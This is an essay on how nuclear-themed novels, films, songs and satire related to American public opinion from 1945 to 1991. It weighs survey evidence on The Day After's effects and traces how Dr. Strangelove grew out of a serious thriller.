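# How satire, films and songs shaped public views of nuclear risk, and what that suggests for AI

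## Nuclear weapons, arms control and the popular works about them, 1945–1991

A single nuclear weapon can destroy a city. The United States dropped two on Japan, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first in 1949, and for the next four decades the two countries built arsenals large enough to destroy each other many times over. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so people formed their picture of nuclear war from news reports, government leaflets, and popular works such as novels, films, jokes and songs. Historians and social scientists still disagree about how far those popular works changed opinion or policy. The question now also matters for artificial intelligence, because films and jokes about it circulate alongside warnings that it could cause human extinction.

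### Deterrence, civil defence and fallout

Two months after the Second World War ended, 53% of Americans polled by Gallup said the country could develop a way to protect itself from atomic bombs, and 22% said it could not, according to Lyons's *The Gallup Brain*. The country developed no such protection. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, in 1952, and long-range missiles followed later in the decade.

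Strategists settled on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. Each side keeps enough weapons safe from a surprise attack to strike back and wreck the attacker's whole society, so an enemy who knows this has no reason to attack first. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, gave the doctrine its best-known name, "Assured Destruction", in 1967. *From Activism to Apathy*, by the historian Paul Boyer (1984), describes the moral problem with this doctrine, which is that a government that wants to avoid nuclear war must show an unwavering will to destroy an entire people, because the threat works only if the other side believes it.

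Civil defence is the effort to help civilians survive if deterrence fails, through shelters, sirens, evacuation plans and school drills. President Kennedy urged a national shelter programme on television in 1961, and his administration then distributed 35 million copies of a booklet. Officials wanted the programme to prepare people, but Boyer says it added to public anxiety. In *The psychological power of nuclear weapons*, Wellerstein (2016) suspects that campaigns against civil defence training helped produce a generation that gives the bomb little thought. He reasons that children who practise hiding under desks come away believing that a war might happen.

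Fallout is the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that later settles, sometimes very far away. An American test series in 1954 spread radioactive ash over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific and caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen eighty-five miles away. Fallout also reached Americans at home. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and in 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, began to show up in American wheat and milk.

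### The first alarm and the quiet that followed

The first peak of public alarm ran from about 1954 to 1963 and focused mainly on nuclear testing. In the United States, the leading group was SANE, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, which started in 1957 with newspaper advertisements and famous sponsors and drew thousands to a rally at Madison Square Garden in May 1960. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament marched between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, with as many as 150,000 people at the height, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue the temporary halt in testing then in effect. Boyer notes, however, that opposition to testing weakened whenever relations with the Soviet Union grew tense and strengthened when they eased.

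After the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The US Senate approved it in September 1963. The treaty was a form of arms control, meaning an agreement that limits the testing, number or deployment of weapons.

Public attention then fell quickly. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem; by 1965 only 16% did. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, attracted only twenty-five in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Yet the weapons programmes sped up, and the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the 1963 test ban treaty than in the five years before it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 aimed to stop more countries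 from acquiring nuclear weapons. The SALT I agreements of 1972 capped missile launchers for five years but left both sides free to improve their warheads.

People worried less about nuclear war after 1963 even as the arsenals grew. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton proposed "psychic numbing", a deadening of feeling in the face of a threat too large to take in, as an explanation. Boyer partly agrees but objects that a permanent feature of the mind cannot explain why worry faded in 1963 and returned around 1980. He looks instead for causes that changed at the right time. The treaties gave an impression of progress, and the risk of war had probably fallen as relations thawed. Underground tests produced no pictures and did not contaminate milk. Publicity for nuclear power made the atom seem benign, and deterrence theory, which few outsiders could follow, reassured people that experts had the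 matter in hand. Then the Vietnam War drew the attention of the press and of protesters. In a 1969 Gallup poll, 63% named Vietnam among the country's main problems and 2% named nuclear war.

### The second alarm and the nuclear freeze

Détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers, broke down in the late 1970s. Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, raised military spending and called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Some of his officials said a nuclear war would be survivable, and one claimed people could shelter in ditches roofed with doors and earth.

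The nuclear freeze was an American campaign for a mutual US–Soviet halt to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, drafted its founding document, the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", for publication in 1980. Peace groups had been asking the United States to stop on its own, and she told them that most Americans would support a halt by both countries. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Wittner, cites polls from 1982 and 1983 showing about 72% in favour and 20% against. Nearly a million people rallied in New York on 12 June 1982, and that autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it.

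Reagan opposed the freeze, arguing that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would lock in its lead. According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, some supporters of earlier treaties thought that the idea, though simple, would take years to negotiate and would distract from agreements that were nearly ready. A freeze resolution lost in the House of Representatives by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982. An amended version passed in May 1983 with so many conditions that both sides declared victory, and the Senate set the idea aside that October.

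The autumn of 1983 was especially tense. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing everyone on board. In *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (2012), the media historian Deron Overpeck writes that in early November the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for a first strike. New American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany despite large protests. Media coverage of the nuclear freeze movement dropped quickly after 1983 and the movement shrank, but the United States and the Soviet Union still signed treaties to scrap their intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and to cut their long-range arsenals in 1991.

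Wittner gives the movement much of the credit, and there is some direct evidence of its influence. According to History News Network, on the evening in 1981 when Reagan proposed removing all such missiles from Europe, a State Department official told an activist, with a chuckle, that the idea had come from the protesters' own banners. The administration meant the offer partly to weaken the protests. Other historians put more weight on Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in Moscow in 1985 and wanted disarmament, also played an important part.

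### The works and their dates

The table places the best-known works beside what was going on when they came out.

| Year | Work | What happens in it | At the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957, 1959 | *On the Beach*, Nevil Shute's novel, then Stanley Kramer's film | The last survivors of a nuclear war wait in Australia for fallout to kill them | Fallout scare; SANE begins |
| 1959 | Tom Lehrer, "We Will All Go Together When We Go" | A jaunty song looks forward to everybody dying at once | Strontium-90 in milk |
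| 1963 | Bob Dylan, "Masters of War" | The singer curses the people who build the weapons | Test ban treaty |
| 1964 | *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's satire | A deranged American general sends bombers to the Soviet Union | Alarm falling |
| 1964 | *Fail Safe*, Sidney Lumet's film of a 1962 novel | A technical fault sends American bombers to Moscow | Alarm falling |
| 1965 | *The War Game*, Peter Watkins's mock documentary | Britain comes under attack; the BBC commissioned the film, then refused to broadcast it | Vietnam War escalates |
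| 1965 | Barry McGuire, "Eve of Destruction" | A protest song lists the world's dangers, the bomb among them | Vietnam War escalates |
| 1982 | *The Atomic Cafe*, a documentary | Old official films about the bomb become black comedy | New York freeze rally |
| 1983 | *WarGames* | A teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a war | Superpower tension |
| 1983 | Nena, "99 Luftballons" | Generals mistake balloons for an attack | Missile protests in Europe |
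| 1983 | *The Day After*, an ABC television film | Missiles destroy Kansas City; about 100 million Americans watch | Airliner shot down; Able Archer |
| 1984 | Frankie Goes to Hollywood, "Two Tribes" | A dance hit mocks the quarrel between the superpowers | Freeze enters the Democratic platform |
| 1984 | *Threads*, a BBC television film | An attack on Britain degrades society for generations | Second alarm |

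The works cluster around the two peaks. Boyer finds the same pattern in larger counts. The number of science-fiction stories about nuclear war rose from the mid-1950s and dropped sharply after the early 1960s, and magazine articles about nuclear weapons surged in 1954 and declined after 1963. A short list of works exaggerates the gap between the peaks, since Hollywood released *Twilight's Last Gleaming*, about a captured missile base, in 1977.

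### Risk perception, salience and efficacy

"Alarm" covers several things that surveys measure separately. Risk perception is how likely and how bad people judge a danger to be, and how strongly they feel about it. In one Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three. The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed that survey and more than fifty other studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). She concluded that the typical American thought nuclear war fairly unlikely but expected to die if it came. Some polls found much more pessimism. Overpeck cites one from late 1981 in which three-quarters expected a nuclear war within a few years. Gallup figures in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* show that 52% of people put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more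 at the end of 1983, compared with 29% by 1989. Fiske's review is the safer guide to average opinion because it covers many studies, while the Gallup series is more useful for showing the direction of change.

The fall from 64% to 16% between 1959 and 1965 was a fall in salience, meaning how much the issue was on people's minds. It does not show that people had come to think a nuclear war would be mild. Fiske found that beliefs about how bad a nuclear war would be had barely changed since 1945, except that the share of people who rated their own chances of survival as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in the early 1980s.

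Efficacy is the belief that one's own or collective action can reduce the danger. Fiske illustrates its absence with a friend who has cancer and a one-in-three chance of dying. The friend thinks she cannot change her odds, so she joins no organisation, seeks no support and carries on as usual. Fiske argues that most Americans were in the same position. They told pollsters they favoured a freeze, but most never signed a petition for one.

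### Which came first, the fear or the film?

Frightening works tend to appear when people are already frightened. If concern rises after a film comes out, the film may have caused the rise, or the events that alarmed the public may also have led a studio to make the film and people to see it.

The dates often suggest that popular works responded to public concern about nuclear weapons rather than created it. Fallout was in the news three years before Shute published *On the Beach*. Support for a nuclear freeze was about 72% in 1982, the year before ABC broadcast *The Day After*, so the film can hardly have created that support. The freeze movement also influenced the film. Overpeck reviewed the list of sources used by its screenwriter, Edward Hume, and found that they either backed a freeze or disarmament or stressed how destructive a nuclear war would be. One was a short film that activists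 had already been showing at freeze meetings.

*Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail Safe* both drew large audiences in 1964, just as Americans were ceasing to worry about nuclear war. The films did not visibly slow this decline, which counts against the idea that cinema has great power over public attention. Concern might have fallen more steeply without them, but this can't be tested.

The works also influenced opinion themselves. In 1970, two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed their students *Hiroshima/Nagasaki*, a documentary about the victims, and found them more opposed to nuclear war straight afterwards. Public alarm was low at the time, so it does not explain the change. Boyer doubted that the change lasted, and compared the students to drivers who slow down after passing a bad accident but soon speed up again. Works could also have a slower effect by influencing a few people.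 Drollette (2026), in the *Introduction* to a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* issue on doomsday films, reports that *On the Beach* helped to inspire Helen Caldicott, who became one of the best-known campaigners of the 1980s. Her book *Nuclear Madness* was among Hume's sources, so *On the Beach* indirectly helped to shape his film more than twenty years later.

The historian of science Spencer Weart traces nuclear fear to well before 1945, arguing in *Nuclear Fear* (1988) and a later revision that nuclear stories reuse very old ones. As Crease summarises it in *Nuclear fear revisited*, the scientist who probes nature's secrets and releases a power he cannot control is a modern version of the alchemist or magician in earlier tales. Scientific American's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* quotes a radio broadcaster who said on the day of Hiroshima, "For all we know we have created a Frankenstein."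 Gordin (2012), reviewing the later revision in *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, quotes Weart's description of nuclear imagery as "one of the most powerful complexes of images ever created outside of religions". If Weart is right, film-makers were working with images and stories their audiences already knew, which would help explain why the films gripped people and also why it is hard to say what they added.

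Weart's inherited images cannot by themselves explain why nuclear fear rose and fell, since Frankenstein was as familiar in 1970 as in 1960. Boyer raises the same objection to psychic numbing. Weart explains the changes by events. He attributes the decline of nuclear fear after 1986 to better relations between Reagan and Gorbachev and, oddly, to the Chernobyl reactor disaster, which deflated the grander claims for nuclear power and slowed the building of reactors. Boyer's cycles fit the dates better. He argues that novels and films "both fed and reflected" the culture's fears, and that when they dried up after 1963, their absence made the danger easier to forget. That is plausible, but he doesn't measure how much the works added to those fears.

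Many critics read the films as symptoms of anxiety without asking how they affected audiences. Boyer, for example, traces *Them!*, in which giant ants emerge from a New Mexico test site, to fears of genetic damage from fallout. Overpeck accepts that the films reflected such worries but complains that studies of them rarely look at how real audiences responded. He quotes the scholar Garth Jowett, who concedes that it is "unclear" whether early nuclear films worked as propaganda but then asserts that they must have affected the audience. Measuring a film's effect requires questioning viewers before and after they watch, and comparing them with people who did not watch. Nobody did this for most of the works in the table, but several teams of researchers had questionnaires ready before *The Day After* was broadcast.

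## What surveys found before and after The Day After

ABC showed *The Day After* on Sunday 20 November 1983. The film follows a surgeon, a farming family, an airman and others around Kansas City as news reports describe a worsening crisis in Germany. Missiles then destroy the city, and most of the characters are killed by the blast, radiation sickness or other survivors. A closing notice told viewers that a real attack would be worse. Immediately afterwards, ABC broadcast *Viewpoint*, a live discussion programme that opened with an interview with George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state.

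Many people expected *The Day After* (1983) to change public opinion. The White House aide Kevin Hopkins previewed the film on 2 November and wrote in a memo the next day that it "could have a significant effect on public opinion". He wanted the administration to prepare a response that would limit the damage or turn the film to its advantage. Nuclear freeze activists hoped the film would bring them recruits, and conservative commentators feared it would cause hysteria.

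ABC had announced the broadcast date in advance, so researchers had time to prepare before-and-after surveys, some of which also covered people who did not watch.

### The size of the audience

Estimates of the audience range from "over 80 million" to 100 million people. Television Quarterly (1984) gives the film a rating of 46 and a share of 62, meaning that 46% of American homes with a television had it on, as did 62% of homes where a set was in use. The country had about 84 million homes with a television, so roughly 38.5 million homes tuned in.

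Estimating the number of viewers from the number of homes requires an assumption about how many people watched each set. Most writers quote 100 million viewers, which works out at 2.6 per home. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) gives a figure of over 80 million, or a little more than two per home. Another article in *Television Quarterly* describes the 100 million as having seen "all or some part" of the film, so the higher figure probably includes many who switched on late or gave up early.

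Even the lower figure is at the top of the range that freeze organisers had forecast. Overpeck found estimates of 30 to 80 million in their memos, and he credits the weeks of controversy with much of the extra audience. The publicity also reached people who never watched the film.

### Opinion on weapons policy and on Reagan

The first pollsters to report had mostly asked about policy and found almost no change. *Television Quarterly* lists polls by the *Washington Post*, by Abt Associates for *Time* magazine, and by Smith, Berlin & Associates for George Washington University. None showed a significant shift in how viewers saw the threat of nuclear war or their own chances of surviving one. Overpeck adds that in the George Washington University poll, support for a nuclear freeze was the same before and after the broadcast.

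Crossen and colleagues ran random nationwide telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. Views on defence, armaments and nuclear war did not shift. The team also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and saw no sign of a new antinuclear crusade. The one unexpected change was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, the public's tendency to back a president when the country seems to be in danger. *Television Quarterly* also reports a slight rise in Reagan's approval rating after the broadcast.

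The George Washington University poll is very probably part of the same study. William Adams, one of the study's researchers, was at that university according to Weigel (1987), and the results match. Counting them separately would overstate the evidence that the film did not change policy opinions.

The film alone probably doesn't fully explain the rally towards Reagan. Shultz told the *Viewpoint* audience that nuclear war was "simply not acceptable" and that the United States kept nuclear weapons only to make sure nobody used them. *Viewpoint* had a rating of 31.8, so about seven homes watched it for every ten that had watched the film. Some of those who answered the later calls had probably just heard the administration agree with the film's message and present its own policy as the remedy. White House aides had also given reporters an eighteen-page booklet on Reagan and peace two days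 earlier.

Abt also polled viewers in Kansas City, which is destroyed in the film. Before the film 52% endorsed American nuclear defence policy, and afterwards 49% did. In a contest between Reagan and Walter Mondale, the leading Democratic contender, 44% would have voted for Reagan before the film and 47% after it. These changes are too small to mean much. If pollsters question 500 people before an event and a different 500 after it, the two percentages can differ by about six points through chance alone, and reliably detecting a three-point change would take more than 2,000 people each time. Overpeck reports that in the national results in *Time*, more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies after watching, and more thought a nuclear war unlikely.

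The survey questions were also crude. Nearly six in ten viewers in the Abt poll approved of the administration's policies on defence against nuclear war, but almost three-quarters disapproved of threatening to use nuclear weapons to defend America's allies, a central part of those policies. When people do not connect a policy's name with its contents, a film can turn them against the contents without changing their approval of the policy.

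For its own survey, ABC hired the research firm R. H. Bruskin, which mainly asked viewers whether they had liked the programme. Most rated it good to excellent, a third thought better of ABC, and 4% reacted badly to the advertisers. Bruskin did not ask whether they had changed their minds about nuclear war.

Support for a freeze also had little room to grow. According to Fiske's review, about 77% of Americans already favoured a mutual freeze, so the film could convert only the remaining quarter, many of whom had thought about the question and disagreed. The *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour* followed two families who had demonstrated on opposite sides. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called the film propaganda meant to condition Americans to disarm. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, called it a slap in the face for the complacent. Both families thought the film argued against deterrence, and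 each judged it by what they already believed. Two families are weak evidence, but they show how tens of millions of people could watch and discuss the film without changing the poll totals.

### Salience, feelings and efficacy

The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak thought the pollsters had asked about the wrong things. In a household survey reported in *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), they questioned the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They asked people how much they thought about nuclear war, how they felt about it, how likely they thought it was, whether they would survive it and would want to, whether they thought their own political actions could help prevent it, and whether they intended to do anything.

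Answers changed on nearly all of these. After the broadcast, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and had less desire to survive one. Their feelings about it were more passive, and their sense of efficacy had fallen. Schofield and Pavelchak call these reactions "depressive". But people were also more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activity, and this increase was largest among those who had watched.

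People can feel less able to make a difference and still intend to do more, since someone can resolve to sign a petition out of alarm while doubting that it will help. Stating an intention to an interviewer also takes little effort. Crossen and colleagues found no lasting surge in what people did. Working out when fear leads to action needs evidence from well beyond this one film.

Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found occurred across their whole sample, including people who had not seen the film. They concluded that the publicity had added to the film's impact. They had treated the film and its publicity together from the start, and subtitled their first report, in 1985, "The impact of a media event".

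The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman reached a similar view in the same year, in *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television*. They found that news coverage and conversation about the film mattered more than watching it. The film itself mainly affected how prominent nuclear war was in people's minds and how much they knew about it. Overpeck cites their work to support the view that the film had little effect on opinion, though he notes that the film made nuclear war seem a more important issue to many viewers. People can think about a danger more often without changing their opinion of what the government should do about it.

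In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) predicted that the film would reduce viewers' intention of stopping nuclear war, because it would frighten them without showing them how to remove the threat. Sixty-three undergraduates filled in questionnaires before and after the film, and 316 students who had not seen it also answered. Viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons. They did not become more favourable towards nuclear warfare itself, but the non-viewers did.

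Steyaert suggests that programmes and conversations prompted by the film made non-viewers think about nuclear war too, and that what they imagined was less terrible than what viewers had seen. This is possible, but the viewers were few and all were students. If different non-viewers answered each time, the shift could also come from the change in respondents. Steyaert acknowledges that most comparable studies of the film had not found similar results.

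The most detailed figures on emotion come from the smallest sample, the 37 volunteers in *War of the Worlds Revisited* (Daniel, Wolff and Smith, 1987). Nineteen watched the film in a Unitarian church, nine in a medical school classroom and nine at home. Almost all had been to college, and 13 were active in groups that campaigned about nuclear war. They filled in standard mood questionnaires just before and just after the film. Average anxiety rose from 40.90 to 54.73 on a scale from 20 to 80. Depression, on a different scale, rose from 12.32 to 20.55, and hostility rose from 8.01 to 12.57. Activists did not react significantly more or less strongly than the others.

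The volunteers were supposed to answer the same questions at home 72 hours later, and 19 did. Their average anxiety score had risen from 43.75 before the film to 55.50 straight after it, and was now 42.17. Their depression scores had fallen back as well. This fits Boyer's doubt that such effects last. However, 18 people did not return the last questionnaire, and anyone still upset might have been less willing to fill it in. One man had already left the study after writing "drained" on his form.

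Daniel and colleagues compared their scores, taken minutes after *The Day After* ended, with those from older experiments. Men who watched *The Day After* gained 11.23 points on anxiety, while men who had watched a film of accidents in a woodworking shop gained 14.04 on the same anxiety scale. On depression, men gained 7.00 points after *The Day After* and 4.53 after a documentary about a slaughterhouse. Daniel and colleagues suggest that *The Day After* raised anxiety less than the workshop film because people defend themselves against a threat as large as nuclear war, or because a workshop accident seems more likely to happen to them.

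Psychologists worried most about children. Chavez, Hamilton and Keilin (1986), in their paper *The Day After*, drew on Schofield and Pavelchak's first report to argue that the film was a powerful emotional stimulus and that children's descriptions of their nuclear fears should differ with age. In the press accounts that Overpeck collected, some children said they would rather die than survive a nuclear war, while others asked when the film was supposed to get scary. Six months later, reporters found one high school senior who expected the nuclear issue to weigh heavily in their first vote, and another student who said that he and his friends thought the film was a flop and had stopped talking about it after a few days.

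### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the conflict between these findings comes from differences in what the surveys asked. Crossen and colleagues and the commercial pollsters asked mostly about policy and the president, while Schofield and Pavelchak asked mostly about feelings, expectations and intentions. A viewer could come away from the film thinking about nuclear war every day and hoping to die in the first blast, yet still believe that a strong deterrent was the best protection.

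The results conflict on two points, though. Schofield and Pavelchak found that people lowered their estimates of their chances of survival and changed their estimates of the probability of nuclear war. The polls listed in *Television Quarterly* showed no significant change in views of the threat or of survival. The timing of the surveys probably explains the difference.

| Study | First questions | Later questions | People who did not watch | What a change could reflect |
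|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schofield and Pavelchak | Two weeks before | After the broadcast | Included | Two weeks of publicity, the film, later discussion, other news |
| Crossen and colleagues | Same evening, before the film | Same evening, after the film | National sample | The film and *Viewpoint* |
| Steyaert | Before the film | After the film | 316 students | The film, campus discussion, other news |
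| Daniel and colleagues | Just before the film | Just after, then 72 hours later | None | The film, and the setting in which volunteers saw it |

By the time the film aired on the evening of 20 November, the publicity had been running for more than a month. The *New York Times* had reported on the film on 6 October, *Time* and *Newsweek* had both covered it by the 24th, and freeze groups had been passing round bootleg copies. Crossen and colleagues' pre-film survey came after all of this, so if the coverage had already made people think harder about nuclear war, respondents' first answers would include that change. Schofield and Pavelchak started two weeks earlier, before the heaviest coverage, so they could detect more of any change, though they probably still missed the first part.

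A longer gap between surveys makes it harder to isolate the film's effect, because other events can also change people's answers. Carl Sagan had described "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would darken and freeze much of the planet, in the mass-circulation magazine *Parade* on 30 October. Newspapers covering the broadcast then explained that the film was not grim enough. Two days after the broadcast, the West German parliament voted to accept the new American missiles, and the next day Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva missile talks. Any of these could have lowered people's hopes of surviving a nuclear war or their belief that they could do anything about it.

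Repeated interviews may also change people. Schofield and Pavelchak questioned the same people twice, and a long interview about nuclear war may itself prompt people to think about the subject and notice the next article on it. This would affect viewers and non-viewers alike, which is the pattern they found. They attributed that pattern to the publicity, which is reasonable given the amount of coverage, but their design cannot rule out the other two explanations.

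### Comparing viewers with non-viewers

The usual way to isolate a film's effect is to take the change among viewers and subtract the change among non-viewers. The idea is that both groups lived through the same news, so whatever is left over must come from the film. With *The Day After* the subtraction removes too much. The changes break down roughly like this:

- Viewers' change = other news + publicity about the film + the film itself
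- Non-viewers' change = other news + publicity about the film
- Difference = the film itself

The publicity would not have existed without the film, so any account of the broadcast's effects should include it. The subtraction removes the publicity's effect along with that of unrelated news.

The Kansas City figures make a convenient example. Support for American nuclear defence policy among viewers went from 52% to 49%, a change of minus three points. *Television Quarterly* gives no figures for non-viewers there, so suppose for the sake of argument that their support fell from 52% to 50%, a change of minus two. The subtraction gives minus three less minus two, or minus one, and an analyst would report that the film cut support by a single point. If the non-viewers' two points came from the walkout in Geneva, that is the right answer. If they came from a month of articles and arguments about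 *The Day After*, the broadcast as a whole moved viewers by three points and the analyst has missed two-thirds of its effect. (Chance could produce all of these changes, as explained above, but the arithmetic is the same in a larger sample.)

If the news and publicity pushed opinion in the same direction as the film, the film's effect on viewers was at least the difference between their change in opinion and that of non-viewers, and at most the viewers' whole change. Narrowing this range would require a group that was exposed to the same news but heard nothing about the film, and hardly any such group existed in the United States in November 1983.

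The subtraction also assumes that viewers and non-viewers were alike beforehand, although people chose whether to watch. Viewers may have followed the publicity more closely, in which case the difference would overstate the film's own effect. The opposite is also possible. Mel Friedman, who wrote *Television Quarterly*'s article on the film, had a friend with a recurring nightmare about nuclear war who kept Valium in her medicine chest in case it came true. She did not watch the film because, she said, "I've already seen it." If many non-viewers were like her, they were among the most frightened people in the country and could hardly have become more so.

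Among Steyaert's students, non-viewers grew more favourable to nuclear warfare and viewers did not. Subtracting the non-viewers' change from the viewers' change therefore gives the film an antiwar effect that comes largely from a shift among people who never saw it. That is a fair reading only if the viewers would have shifted in the same way had they not watched. On Steyaert's own explanation, they would have, because of talk that the film had started.

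### Polls from 1980 to 1991

Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, sees no change in the country's expectations of nuclear war around the broadcast. He collected 44 poll questions from 1980 to 1991 about whether a nuclear war was likely or inevitable, and averaged the share of people who expected one in each year. The average was highest in 1982, the year before the film, at 40.25%. It was 38.86% in 1983 and 22.5% in 1991. Pollsters asked seven of the questions in 1983, four of them in November or December.

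This series is weak because it averages questions with different wording. One pollster asked about the next few years, another about the next five to ten, and a third whether nuclear war was inevitable at any time. In one Roper poll, 17% thought a nuclear war very likely and 26% fairly likely, and Powell counts both groups, for a total of 43%. Fewer people will seem to expect war in a year when pollsters asked about the near future than in a year when they asked about any time, even if nobody has changed their mind. The 1986 figure of only 12.5% comes from a single survey with two questions, one of which was about war with China. The difference between 1982 and 1983 is therefore too small to interpret. The long decline is more believable because the Gallup series on the chance of a world war also fell between 1983 and 1989.

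Powell also found a poll question that was repeated with the same wording. Yankelovich, Skelly & White, polling for *Time*, asked seven times between 1983 and 1985 whether the possibility of nuclear war worried people personally a lot, a little or not at all.

| When the survey ended | Worried "a lot" |
|---|---|
| 27 June 1983 | 51% |
| 22 September 1983 | 59% |
| 8 December 1983 | 60% |

Worry rose by eight points between June and late September, a period that included the attack on the Korean airliner. It rose by one point over the period that included *The Day After*, the nuclear winter campaign and the Soviet walkout. The share of people who were at least a little worried was 86% in September, 85% in December and nearly 80% in November 1985.

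Powell suggests that the public was already as worried as it could be. This fits the worry question, where few people were left to alarm, but it fits the expectation of war less well, since about six in ten Americans did not expect one and could have changed their minds. A simpler explanation is that the film gave them no reason to. It leaves unclear which side started the war and spends most of its time on the consequences, so viewers see how terrible a nuclear war would be but learn little about how likely one is. A work can affect how severe people think a risk is without affecting how likely they think it is. The change that Schofield and Pavelchak found in estimates of the probability counts against this explanation, but the national polls support it.

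Two other results in Powell's paper are consistent with the film making nuclear war more salient and weakening the wish to survive one. In early December 1983, 18% of those surveyed named nuclear war or arms control as the country's main problem, twice the average for the year, though 52% named the economy. The share who told the *Los Angeles Times* they would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war rose from 53% in March 1982 to 63% in November 1985. Schofield and Pavelchak found a shift in this direction within weeks of the broadcast. But the newspaper's polls are more than three years apart, and the theory of nuclear winter could account for as much of the increase as the film. Even before either appeared, most people said they would not want to survive.

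### A film with the opposite politics

Some people joked that ABC should follow *The Day After* with a sequel in which the Red Army marches into Kansas City. In 1987 the network broadcast something close to that, a long miniseries called *Amerika* set in a United States under Soviet control. Viewers could easily take it as an argument for a stronger defence.

Adams also ran a before-and-after survey for the series *Amerika*. Weigel, a conservative commentator, disliked both the fear that *The Day After* had relied on and the alarm with which some psychiatrists greeted *Amerika*, and he thought the "politics of fear" would eventually harm public debate. He nevertheless conceded that the numbers, for the time being, supported another commentator, Ben Wattenberg, who had compared the expected effect to a dog that did not bark. *Amerika* is a useful check on the earlier results. If *The Day After*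 had failed to change policy opinions only because so many Americans already agreed with it about the freeze, a series that pushed the other way should have had more room to change them.

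## Nuclear satire: Dr. Strangelove, Tom Lehrer and jokes about civil defence

ABC's *The Day After* and *Amerika* were meant to frighten viewers, but other writers and performers had been joking about nuclear war since the 1950s. Their satire mostly exaggerated the faults of the officials, generals and experts who planned for a nuclear war or told the public how to survive one. The best-known example is Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb*, which opened in January 1964.

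### How a thriller became a comedy

Kubrick based *Dr. Strangelove* on *Red Alert*, a serious thriller that Peter George, a Royal Air Force officer, published in 1958. According to *The Biography of the Film*, a thesis chapter on the production, an unstable American general in George's story sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The calm, capable president helps the Soviets shoot the bombers down and, when one gets through, agrees to sacrifice Atlantic City in return. That bomber's bomb fails and the two countries avoid war. George, who distrusted generals but believed in deterrence, has the president conclude that war will become pointless once both sides have missiles that retaliate automatically.

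Professional strategists liked the book. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on deterrence, gave away about four dozen copies and discussed it in a 1960 article. Lindley (2009), in *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie*, says Kubrick discovered the novel through that article. The film scholar Charles Maland, in a 1979 essay, credits a recommendation from the head of London's Institute for Strategic Studies. In both accounts, Kubrick found the novel through the strategists he went on to mock. He, Schelling and George then spent an afternoon trying to rework the plot so that missiles started the war instead of bombers. They gave up because missiles would arrive too soon for the president to argue with anyone about what to do.

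Kubrick had read 70 or 80 books on nuclear strategy and meant to make a serious film. As he worked out how each scene would really go, he kept discarding ideas because audiences would laugh at them. After a month or so he decided that the discarded ideas were "the things which were most truthful", and he hired the comic novelist Terry Southern to help with the script. They made the president ineffectual and the Soviet leaders as foolish as the Americans, and they let the last bomb go off and everybody die.

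### The doomsday machine, the gaps and Plan R

The central joke of Dr. Strangelove follows the logic of deterrence. Once the enemy's missiles have landed, retaliating gains the victim nothing, so the enemy may doubt the threat to retaliate. One remedy is to take away the choice. In the film, the Soviet Union has connected buried bombs to computers that will set them off if a nuclear weapon hits the country, killing all life on the surface of the earth, and nobody can switch them off. Dr. Strangelove, the president's German-born scientific adviser, explains admiringly that the machine has to work this way because human beings might lose their nerve. He then realizes that it can only deter people who know it exists, and the Soviets have kept it secret.

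Before Kubrick made *Dr. Strangelove*, Herman Kahn had considered a doomsday machine like the film's in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). Kahn was a strategist at RAND, a research institute funded by the Air Force. He wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable, and he rejected the doomsday machine because nobody could control it. Kubrick imagined a government that built one anyway. Twenty years after the film, the Soviet Union tested Perimetr, a partly automated system for launching a retaliatory strike. *50 Years Later "Dr. Strangelove" Remains a Must-See Film* (Mason, 2014) reports that a colonel in the Soviet rocket forces told his superiors it made no sense to hide Perimetr from the Americans.

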